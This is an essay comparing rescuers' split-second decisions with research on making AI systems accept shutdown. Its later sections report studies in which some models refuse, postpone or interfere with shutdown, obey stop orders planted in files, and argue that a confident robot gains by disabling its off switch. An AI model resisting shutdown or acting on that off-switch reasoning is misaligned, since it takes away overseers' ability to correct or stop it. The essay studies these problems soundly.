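Cushman proposes that we attach cached values to kinds of conduct as well as to levers. In one experiment he reviews, people fired a fake gun at somebody or struck a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when people only watched somebody else do it or made a similar movement that didn't imitate harm. Nobody expected any harm to follow, so the aversion seems to attach to the act itself. In another study, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were also more likely to condemn harming one person to save several, even when the questions were asked two years apart. How upset they would be to see a footballer break his leg predicted those judgements weakly or not at all.

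Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third system, a reflexive or "Pavlovian" one that approaches good things and draws back from bad ones. In her account, a person's action depends on the combined strength of the three systems. On the thin ice, a cached value of +3 and a computed value of −9 would keep a person on the bank if they counted equally. If the cached value counted four times as much, the total would be 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = +0.6, and the person would go. Crockett cites evidence that stress shifts control toward cached values. Someone could therefore crawl out on thin ice in a panic and later be unable to see why.

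That is probably the best case for thinking that some rescues are habits, and it offers a mechanism for Rand's idea of a cooperative default. A child whose parents praise her for helping, and whose friends return her favours, could end up with a positive cached value for helping that no longer depends on what any particular act of help will achieve. Crockett also suggests that people might learn values for things they have never done by watching others, or by imagining an action and its results in advance, which would include imagining a rescue. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) reports that people relied more on cached values when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harm to themselves.

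Nearly all of this evidence concerns an aversion to harming people. That aversion holds a person back, whereas a rescuer has to move towards something frightening. Critics of Cushman's theory add that nobody has shown that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgements, although the theory implies they should. We can only guess whether a cached liking for helping could be strong enough to take someone into a burning car.

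Explaining a fast rescue as a reflex is no easier. Crockett's Pavlovian system usually suppresses action when a person expects something bad, so flames should keep people back. The pull towards a helpless victim that Stephanie Preston describes would have to be a second reflex that overcomes the first.

Crockett's theory may still help explain why rescuers seem to disregard their own danger. She suggests that people looking ahead stop following a line of thought when it leads to something awful. A man on the thin ice who avoided thinking about his own death would count only the child's chance, 0.3 × 10 = +3, and would go. If the child were already safe, he would have no reason to go. His act would be aimed at saving the child but would take no account of his own risk. This extends Crockett's idea, which she applies to judgements about runaway trolleys, and it would not cover Jason Dunham's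 case. A soldier who means to stop a blast with his body cannot leave his own injury out of the plan, because the plan depends on it.

### Kermit Kubitz's two thoughts

Of the medallists' accounts, Kubitz's bears most directly on these distinctions. He fought a man armed with a knife in a bakery, and told a reporter he had only two thoughts: he had to get the man out of the door, and "oh my God, this guy could kill me, too". He then described ending up on his back with the knife in his ribs and said, "I think it was just instinct."

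Kubitz's first thought was a fairly specific aim. He could have tried to disarm the man, pull the girl away or shout for help, but he wanted the attacker out of the building, which would protect the girl and everyone else in the bakery. His second thought was about the danger to himself. He doesn't say that he weighed the two thoughts against each other, so his decision was probably intuitive in the sense that Rand and Epstein's raters had in mind. But it came with a plan and a correct estimate of the danger, which makes it very different from a reflex such as a blink. When Kubitz called it instinct, he probably meant that he had not debated with himself.

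Kubitz's statement is weaker evidence about what he would have done in different circumstances. If the man had run out before Kubitz reached him, a rescuer whose aim was to get him out of the door would have stopped and turned to the girl, while one with an ingrained response to an attack might have chased him down the street. Kubitz's rule about defending his platoon fits a cached value better, since it commits him to acting but doesn't address whether the action would work. Like any medallist, he could also have remembered his two thoughts as neater than they were.

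### Rescuers who changed their method or went back

Rescuers' actions can reveal some of what their accounts leave out. Often, during a rescue that takes several minutes, the first attempt fails or the situation changes, and what the rescuer does next shows whether the result mattered to them.

Wesley Autrey's rescue on the subway track comes closest to a natural experiment. He tried to pull a man off the rails, and when he couldn't move him, he lay down on top of him, a different way of keeping him alive. If the sight of the man had simply triggered pulling, Autrey would have gone on pulling until the train arrived. He kept the same aim when the first means failed, which is how psychologists ordinarily recognise a goal.

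William Pennel's return to the burning car is a different kind of evidence. He learned nothing about the fire from the neighbour's shout that more people were inside, but it changed what he could expect to achieve by going back. People can learn to respond to a shouted word without thinking, as soldiers do, but an untrained man who runs back because he has heard that somebody is still inside is most plausibly acting on what he has just learned. Judd Bronson's three sticks and Frank LaFerrara's course along the beach show the same attention to results, although both men were already carrying out the rescue.

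That last qualification applies to all of them. Autrey changed his method after he had jumped, and Pennel heard the shout after his first dash. The first move could be automatic even if the person then pursues the victim's safety very flexibly. A smoker may reach for a cigarette out of habit and then search three drawers for a lighter. In Kubitz's case, instinct might have supplied the aim that then guided what he did.

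Some rescues look more like reflexes. The non-swimmers in the Chinese drowning reports, who had almost no chance of saving anyone and a large chance of drowning, resemble the man who goes onto thin ice because of a cached value. But they may have misjudged the depth, or felt that even the slimmest chance of saving a child was worth the risk. Carnegie medals can't show whether fast rescues are goal-directed or reflexive, because the Fund honours extraordinary risk. Someone who hears the ice crack and crawls back to find a rope is behaving as a goal-directed rescuer should, but is less likely to win a medal than someone who carries on, so the medallists include too few people who stopped.

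The evidence favours the view that most fast rescues, once under way, are directed at the goal of saving the victim. There is much less evidence that rescuers are guided in the same way by their own survival, and hardly any on whether the first step is goal-directed. The Carnegie Hero Fund's unsuccessful nominations, which it is now digitising, might help. Researchers could search them for people who had started towards a victim when somebody else got there first, and record whether they stopped. They could also stage this situation in virtual reality, with a second rescuer who reaches the victim a moment after the participant sets off. They would have to allow for participants who could not stop in time, because their behaviour would look habitual for a second or so.

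### Acting for a reason without deliberating

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can act for a reason without deliberating. If that is impossible, what Kubitz did was splendid but not fully his own action.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think that people constantly act for reasons without deliberating. They argue that deliberating is itself something people do, often for a reason, such as the importance of a choice. If every act done for a reason had to follow from deliberation, a person would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on forever. Since people do deliberate for reasons, some acts done for reasons must come without prior deliberation. On their account, Kubitz acted for a reason if he wanted the girl to be safe, believed that getting the man out would protect her, and acted because that desire and belief made sense of what he did.

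Peter Railton reaches a similar conclusion by considering skill. A good conversationalist responds to a friend's change of mood before she could say what she noticed, and her reply is still apt. Railton also thinks that feelings and intuitions can draw on a detailed picture of the world built up through experience. If he is right, people can work out an action's consequences without being aware of doing so, and we should not assume that fast choices rely on cached values and only slow ones look ahead.

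Other philosophers require more. Christine Korsgaard holds that a person has a reason only if she can step back from her impulse and endorse it on reflection. Neil Levy argues that people deserve praise or blame for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral importance. Most medallists would easily meet Levy's condition, because they knew that somebody was about to die and that they might die too. Korsgaard's condition is harder for them to meet if the reflection has to happen at the time. A defender could allow it to come earlier, in something like Darryn Frost's resolve to stand up to attackers, but then a person's considered view could differ from the impulse that moved him. Steven Gallant, for example, had resolved to renounce violence before he went to fight Usman Khan.

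The regress argument refutes the claim that every act requires prior deliberation. It does not refute the claim that acting for a reason requires awareness of that reason, since being aware of a reason need not be a further act. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument is therefore decisive against a view that few careful philosophers hold, but less so against Levy. It does show that a rescuer's statement "I didn't think" is not grounds for denying that the rescuer had a reason.

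In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that staying fearless in a sudden danger is a better sign of courage than staying fearless in a foreseen one, because someone with warning can prepare and calculate, while someone without it has only his character to rely on. This is hard to reconcile with his claims that acts done on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen, and that a virtuous person chooses virtuous acts for their own sake. His readers usually answer that the person made the choice earlier, over years of acting well, and that the sudden act expresses it.

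For Aristotle, an animal that rushes at a hunter because it is in pain is not brave, and a man driven by anger is brave only if he also chooses the act and has the right end in view. Courage therefore requires an aim, and whether an act has one is the question the rat experiments were designed to answer. Pennel had an aim by the third time he went into the car, when he knew that someone was still in the back seat. We know how quickly he made his first run from the house, barefoot and half asleep, but not whether he had an aim then.

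## How an AI system could come to accept being shut down

Nobody designed William Pennel's first dash towards the burning car, and nobody can now find out whether it had an aim. An AI system's developers have more say over how it responds. They can try to build a system that stops because it predicts that stopping will turn out better, or they can train it to stop regardless of what it predicts. The first kind of system may predict wrongly, and the second may stop for the wrong instruction or fail to recognise the right one.

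### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of delivering the coffee if it stays on and no chance if someone switches it off. If a delivery is worth 1 and being on is worth nothing in itself, staying on is worth 0.9 and being switched off is worth 0. Staying on is also better if the job is curing a disease or making paperclips. Self-preservation is then a subgoal, useful for almost any other goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, stresses that this incentive does not come from a built-in instinct. The robot would have no reason to stay on once the coffee had arrived.

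Other goals can outweigh an AI system's reason to stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that some, such as respecting people's preferences, count against resisting shutdown. If the coffee robot also loses 2 whenever it defies its owner, staying on against her orders is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it shuts down. Thorstad focuses mainly on shutdowns that would prevent a catastrophe for humanity, and adds that such a catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals.

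He also disputes a mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) that training will often produce agents that avoid shutdown. They imagine an agent that can shut down or carry on in a situation it never met in training, and assume it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have made it behave perfectly in training. For a reward function that makes shutting down best, they swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The swapped function fits the training just as well, but it makes carrying on best if the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. With nine such states, every function that makes shutting down best has nine equally likely counterparts that don't, so the agent has at most about a one-in-ten chance of shutting down.

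Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, and he argues that current models also apply what they have learned to new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which concern most rearrangements of an agent's values, tell us little about how the agent will behave. These objections weaken the claim that trained systems will probably resist shutdown, but an agent with only one goal, which it cannot reach while switched off, still has an incentive to resist.

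### Deferring to someone who may know better

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that will affect a person. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or defer to her by telling her what it proposes and waiting while she decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to a person and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to her and she judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone because her decision, unlike a random power cut, gives it information it lacks.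 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result.

But people make mistakes. The table shows what happens if the person decides wrongly one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad. The last column gives the highest error rate at which deferring is still the robot's best choice.

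| Probability that the action is worth +10, not −20 | Acting at once | Deferring to someone who never errs | Deferring to someone who errs one time in ten | Highest error rate at which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

As the robot becomes more certain that the action is good, the person's veto becomes more likely to block something useful than to prevent harm. At a probability of 0.95, the robot already does slightly better by disabling the switch, and at 1 it does better if there is any chance that the person will err. Disabling the switch is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

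But the robot calculates with its own probabilities. A robot that is certain and mistaken reaches the same conclusion as the car, and that is the robot people most need to be able to stop. A system that learns from experience also tends to become more certain, so a strong reason to defer can weaken even if nobody changes the system's aim.

One remedy is to keep the robot uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Uncertainty may not be enough, however, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much of it will be too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the action only from the person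 at the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

Thorstad is more optimistic, because a request to shut down changes the situation in which the agent chooses. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it once he tells it to. Likewise, an agent can prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on may end very badly, and an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to defy them. The evidence will have little effect on an agent that is sure of its own judgement, so the objection from overconfidence still applies. Caring about people's wishes is a stronger safeguard, if training can produce it.

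### Training a system to stop

A dog that drops its find on command may simply have learned to open its mouth at a certain word, without predicting anything. Developers can give an AI system a similar disposition to accept shutdown.

A language model's behaviour depends on numbers called weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of the reply they want and adjust the weights to make that reply more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and developers adjust the weights to favour those that earn a high reward. After enough examples of a system stopping when an operator tells it to, the instruction alone can make stopping the most probable response. The system no longer has to predict whether stopping is best, much as a well-practised rat presses its lever without regard to the pellet. Because the response doesn't depend on a reason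 for stopping, overconfidence can't undermine it by removing that reason.

Training on examples can teach a system to respond to the wrong cue. If the operator in every example has the authority to shut the system down and writes "shut down immediately", a system that responds to the operator's authority and one that responds to those three words will score equally well. The second might stop for anyone who typed the words and carry on if the operator wrote "that's enough for today". *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem. The models most willing to obey genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with a fake one planted in a file.

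Developers can also intervene while a model is running, using activation steering to change its internal signals without changing its weights. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried this on a very small language model. The model read invented scenarios and chose between two answers, STOP, which accepted a shutdown, and KEEP, which left the process running. If a detector flagged a scenario as being about shutdown and the model favoured KEEP, the procedure pushed the model's signals towards STOP at up to five strengths and kept the weakest push that changed the answer.

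The procedure changed the model's answer in two of the 40 shutdown scenarios used for validation and two of the 96 held back for the final test. Each change occurred only when the two answers appeared in one particular order, which is a very superficial cue. The detector also missed a quarter of the shutdown scenarios in the final test. Steering changed none of the model's answers to unrelated questions. The model was only choosing between the letters A and B, with no process to stop, and Davaripour does not claim that the method would enforce a shutdown in practice.

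### Making the time of shutdown irrelevant

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants a disposition simpler than obedience, so he proposes training AI agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he argues that even "never resist shutdown" is hard to teach, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that stays on by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that stays on by pleasing its user is not.

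Ordinary indifference would not reliably make an agent accept shutdown. If an agent is exactly indifferent between being switched off at noon and in the evening, a slight improvement to the evening option makes it prefer the evening, and it may then resist a noon shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it would be switched off at noon either way, it chooses the outcome that leaves more money in its user's account. But it has no preference between an outcome that ends at noon and one that ends in the evening, however much money is involved. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

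People have such gaps in their preferences too. Someone may have no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose the mint with chips over plain mint. Adding raisins to the mint would make them prefer pistachio, whereas no improvement to either option, however large, should make the agent prefer noon to evening or evening to noon.

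Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of the different shutdown times. Suppose an agent that leaves its off switch alone will earn its user £100 if it is shut down at noon and £200 if it is shut down in the evening, and that the two times are equally likely. Spending £10 to block the switch would raise its chance of lasting until the evening to 90 per cent.

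| | Earned by noon | Earned by evening | Chance of lasting until evening | Expected earnings | Sum that ignores the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | £100 | £200 | 50% | £150 | £300 |
| Block it | £90 | £190 | 90% | £180 | £280 |

An agent that maximises expected earnings blocks the shutdown switch, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because it adds up what it would earn if shut down at each possible time, without weighting those amounts by their probability. He compares it to a person who is certain that they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would not spend money on safety but might still work hard. The argument does not depend on the agent having good aims, since an agent that wanted only paperclips would also refuse to use any paperclips to stay switched on.

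*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train an agent to accept being shut down. The agent plays the same small puzzle repeatedly, without remembering earlier rounds, and can choose a short or a long game each time. The more often it has made a choice, the smaller the reward for making it again. With the paper's setting, an agent that has chosen the short game twice has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the short game again and by about 1.11 if it switches to the long one. Because the agent can't remember what it chose, it does best by picking a length at random and then playing that game as well as possible.

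In a later post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team applied this training to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on a different kind of question, in which they could give something up to delay shutdown. Before the training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Afterwards the figures were 0.30 and 0.23. These probabilities are still well above zero, and they come from answers to written puzzles. The team also tested cases where delaying shutdown improved the score at every length, so that an agent of Thornley's kind should choose to delay. Qwen did, but Llama became reluctant even then, as if it had learned to avoid anything that affected its shutdown time.

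Thorstad's main objection is that an agent performs worse if it is indifferent to how long it runs. When a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent goes for the 100, while one that picks a length at random averages 50.5. He compares the indifferent agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and so overlooks that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues accept that collecting fewer coins is a drawback. Thornley expects his agents to be useful anyway, because they would still choose whatever works best given each possible shutdown time.

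The proposal also does not ensure that an agent will obey a spoken instruction to stop. An agent that will not give up anything to keep its switch from working may still ignore the instruction if it loses nothing by doing so, since it has no preference either way. Developers would need to train it to obey as well, or keep a switch that works without its cooperation.

### Written rules and stated reasons

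Developers of the largest models have also published rules on shutdown. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution describing the character it wants them to have. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may object openly and decline work that it judges wrong, but may not express its disagreement through deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect and could leave a model with bad values that nobody has noticed. But it does not want the commitment to depend on Claude's other values, or on how much Claude doubts its own judgement.

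That last condition addresses the weakness in the off-switch game, where a robot defers only as long as it is uncertain. Anthropic hopes that Claude will agree with the reasons for accepting shutdown, but wants it to accept shutdown even if it disagrees. This resembles the witness in the first section who has thought about what they may lose by testifying and tells the truth whatever the verdict.

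The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid models to pursue goals beyond those that follow from their instructions, and name self-preservation and evading shutdown as examples. A ban on valuing survival as an end in itself would not stop the coffee robot, which values survival only as a means. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring that a model working on its own for a long time have an agreed scope and a point at which its permission expires unless someone renews it.

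A published rule affects a model only through training. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI described in 2024, models learn the text of safety rules and practise reasoning about them before they answer. Anthropic researchers reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that a model can carry a behaviour into new situations better when its training includes the reasons for it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this idea on a deliberately trivial habit in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small model to put its final answers to maths problems in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to questions on other topics, such as gift advice.

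| What the model trained on | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| Boxed maths answers only | 10.3% |
| The same, with a neutral sentence that doesn't mention boxes | 62.5% |
| The same, with a sentence saying that it always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| As in the row above, but with no direct training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

When trained on examples alone, the model treated boxing answers as part of maths, and a similar surface cue could also undermine a trained response to shutdown. The added sentence nearly removed the problem. The researchers call this sentence a reason, but it only states a general rule without saying why anyone should follow it. The result for the neutral sentence is also awkward, because the model boxed more than half of its answers after training with words that had nothing to do with boxes. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this.

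They then trained another small model to argue for its own continued operation, and tested it in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The version whose training answers explained most fully why its survival mattered showed the strongest self-preservation. When it played a university help-desk assistant, it repeatedly recommended that the university keep it running during a change of systems, although the user had asked only for a short note. Giving a model reasons can therefore strengthen its resistance to shutdown as well as its acceptance. The experiment compared fuller reasons with thinner ones, rather than with none, because even the weakest version kept some practical arguments for continuing to run.

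Training can also wear off. Li and colleagues had taught a larger model to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, to reduce self-interested behaviour such as copying itself elsewhere. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later training on harmless material could erase the effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. The effect lasted longer if the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy, or if the original training had included some of its own ordinary answers. A developer who has taught a model to accept shutdown would need to test it again after every update.

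### How far the comparison with rescuers goes

The test that would separate a goal-directed rescue from a reflex also works on AI systems. The tester repeats the same authorised instruction to stop but raises the value of the unfinished task. The coffee robot that loses 2 by defying its owner will stop when the task is worth 1 and carry on when it is worth 5, whereas a system that follows a rule to stop when told will stop both times. Testers can run the same model through both versions, which is impossible with Pennel.

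The comparison also helps explain why a developer might prefer a system that doesn't calculate. If a system works out the value of carrying on each time someone tells it to stop, its operator has the same reason to distrust it that the partner in the envelope game has to distrust a player who looks inside the envelope. The player needs a valuable relationship for not looking to be worthwhile, but a trained system needs no such reward because its developers choose its disposition.

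Thornley's agent also resembles the man on thin ice, described earlier, who thinks only of the child's chances. Both pursue an aim in the world and disregard their own survival. But the man disregards a danger he would normally fear, while the agent has no fear to overcome.

Rescuers and AI systems differ mainly in why they would avoid their own end. Animals that fled from danger left more descendants, so a rescuer has to act against an evolved fear. A robot told to fetch coffee avoids shutdown only because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Language models complicate this contrast because they learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, suggests that the self-preservation seen in current models is mostly a pattern picked up from such text. If so, a model can behave as though it feared death without having evolved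 any fear. Mao offers little evidence for this, but usefully distinguishes a system that is indifferent to its own end from one that has merely learned not to express a preference. The two would look alike in a test, just as a calm rescuer may look like a frightened one who hides it.

Shutdown may also be reversible, unlike a rescuer's death, because a model's weights remain on disk and an operator can start it again. Anthropic has said that it will keep the weights of the models it has released for as long as the company exists, barring extreme circumstances. A temporary stop can still delay an agent's goal, and retraining could replace that goal altogether. Even so, it is misleading to call an AI system's acceptance of a pause "self-sacrifice", because for people the word implies a serious risk of death.

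Rescuers also act differently from a system that accepts shutdown. They go towards danger, often against advice, while the system stops when an authorised person tells it to. Majiah Washington went against a dispatcher's advice and Steven Gallant disobeyed his prison officer's order to stay put, and both were probably right. An AI system that overrode an instruction in the same way, because it judged that lives depended on its continuing to run, would be resisting shutdown.

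## What AI systems do when told to stop

Biyani and colleagues tested how AI models respond to requests to stop. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request, and observed what a model did next. Their results show how often current models stop. The results also give some evidence about why, because the researchers varied the request's wording, its place in the recording, and whether the model could check who sent it.

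### How often models stop

The recordings came from three sources. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains sessions in which developers worked with a coding assistant. The researchers combined 50 tasks or sessions from each source with ten interruption points, six requests and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

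Each model's instructions identified a trusted operator and listed four possible replies: stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's digital signature. A model that ran the check was told the request was genuine and could then choose again.

When told to stop, models postponed, refused or carried on in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Alibaba model, on Terminal-Bench 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent on any of the three.

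These rates leave out replies in which a model neither stopped nor did any further work, such as empty or garbled ones. On Terminal-Bench 2 another 6.0 per cent of replies were like this, so models stopped in 90.3 per cent of tests. Some of the counted failures, however, seem to be cases where the model used the wrong command. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

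The tests were also replays. The researchers blocked every command the models tried to run, and no live process depended on their answers. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so the researchers had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The same judges gave transcripts of real use an average of 0.81. The SWE-chat developer sessions are therefore the most realistic of the three settings, though we can't tell from the judges' estimates whether the tested models recognised a test.

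### The same words from a different place

If certain words alone trigger stopping, it should not matter who sent them. Biyani and colleagues repeated the two benchmark tests without naming a trusted operator or offering a signature to check. They also hid one of the six requests, a report that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, in files and database results that a model read while working. Stopping was the wrong response to the hidden message, because anyone who can edit a file could plant one.

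The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2 and counts only replies in which the model actually stopped.

| Model | All six requests, sender verifiable | All six requests, sender not verifiable | Overseer request, sent directly, not verifiable | Overseer request, planted in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 100% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 100% | 15 of 32 |
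| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 100% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 96% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 82% | 0 of 32 |

Fable 5 failed to stop in 23.0 per cent of runs without verification and 6.1 per cent of runs with it, a large gap. The researchers compare 23.0 per cent with 0.0 per cent, but the second figure leaves out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task.

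Six of the seven models stopped less often when they could not verify the sender, so they were not responding to the words alone. In the verifiable runs, however, the instructions also told the model in advance whom to trust, so the signature was not the only difference. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the signature in only 6.9 per cent of those runs but stopped in 99.7 per cent, so the advance notice may have been enough for that model.

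The last two columns allow a cleaner comparison because only the location of the request differs. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped every time for the direct request and four times in five for the planted one, so it usually stopped wherever the request appeared. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped every time for the direct request, but for only five of the 32 planted ones. A model that readily obeys a direct request is therefore not necessarily easy to fool with a planted one. The exact rates are uncertain because each model received only 32 planted requests, 20 of them in code files.

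Neither pattern shows whether a model stops for a reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have taken the planted order to be genuine, and a person fooled by a forged order would stop too. The ability to tell senders apart does not prove reasoning either. A robot in the off-switch game would have this ability because it defers only to someone whose decision gives it information, and a forged request gives it none. But training could produce the same behaviour more simply. Attackers hide instructions in data to hijack AI agents (prompt injection), and developers have an obvious motive to train models to disregard such text. After that training, a message's location or signature could become part of the cue for stopping, as a guard dog may obey only its handler's voice without knowing why.

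A model that stops when it has good evidence of the sender's authority is much safer than one that stops whenever it sees a certain phrase, and stopping on such evidence is roughly what shutdown acceptance requires. To show that a model stops for a reason, a test would have to keep the sender's authority the same and change what stopping achieves.

### When the task is no longer worth finishing

One of the six requests came close to making the task worthless, much as the rat experiments made the food worthless. In it, the team said it had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. The table gives the share of Terminal-Bench 2 runs without verification in which models failed to stop.

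| What the request reported | All seven models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| The task's remaining budget of text is nearly used up | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Nothing, only an instruction to stop now | 23.7% | 50.0% |
| A scheduled shutdown | 22.5% | 42.9% |
| An emergency elsewhere needs the resources | 18.3% | 32.0% |
| The team has cancelled the task | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| A human overseer has ordered a halt | 3.1% | 0.0% |

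Kimi K3 ignored half of the plain instructions to stop but none of the cancellations, as one would expect if it kept working to finish the job. But it also stopped every time the overseer told it to, even though that order didn't make the task any less valuable. Either the mention of a human in charge is itself a cue to stop, or the model gives the overseer's wishes more weight than the task. The six messages differ in several ways at once, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison cannot show which feature mattered.

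The evidence is mixed on whether agents fail to comply more often when the request to stop comes later in a task. On SWE-bench Verified, failures to comply rose from 0.3 per cent of replies near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, and agents more often claimed that the work was almost done. This may reflect reluctance to abandon a nearly finished job. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, the rate peaked at 4.5 per cent in the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Between those points, agents less often put the task first, described the work as nearly finished or called the request suspicious.

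Some failures came from misreading the instruction. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that ordered it to stop as a deadline, and wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

The researchers used another model to sort the explanations AI systems gave when they failed to comply. On SWE-bench Verified, 52.1 per cent of the non-compliant replies contained no justification. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common explanation, at 38.6 per cent, was that the request looked suspicious, while 22.0 per cent of the replies gave priority to the task.

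A model's explanation of its behaviour, like a medallist's "I just reacted", is not a direct record of what caused it. Most of the replies that called the request suspicious came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check, which would have settled the doubt at once. Either the doubt was not what kept the model working, or the model failed to connect the doubt with the check. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the failures to comply came even after a check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one such case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, explaining that its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

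### Whether unclear instructions explain resistance

In the replays, a model could refuse to stop but could not interfere with the means of stopping it. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models that opportunity. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that several of thirteen models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to complete a simple task, some despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Behaviour differed greatly between models and also depended on the clarity, strength and placement of the instruction.

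Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that the models were confused about what their users wanted. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When they made it clear that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The models also shut down without trouble when told to do so after finishing the task.

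A reader of their post objected that the original instruction was not very ambiguous, because someone taking a quiz who had been told to give up their pen if asked would not try to hide it. A co-author replied that the test was more like an escape room. In the co-author's view, the problems were trivially easy and the shutdown warning was sudden and dramatic, so the model often treated getting around the warning as the real puzzle.

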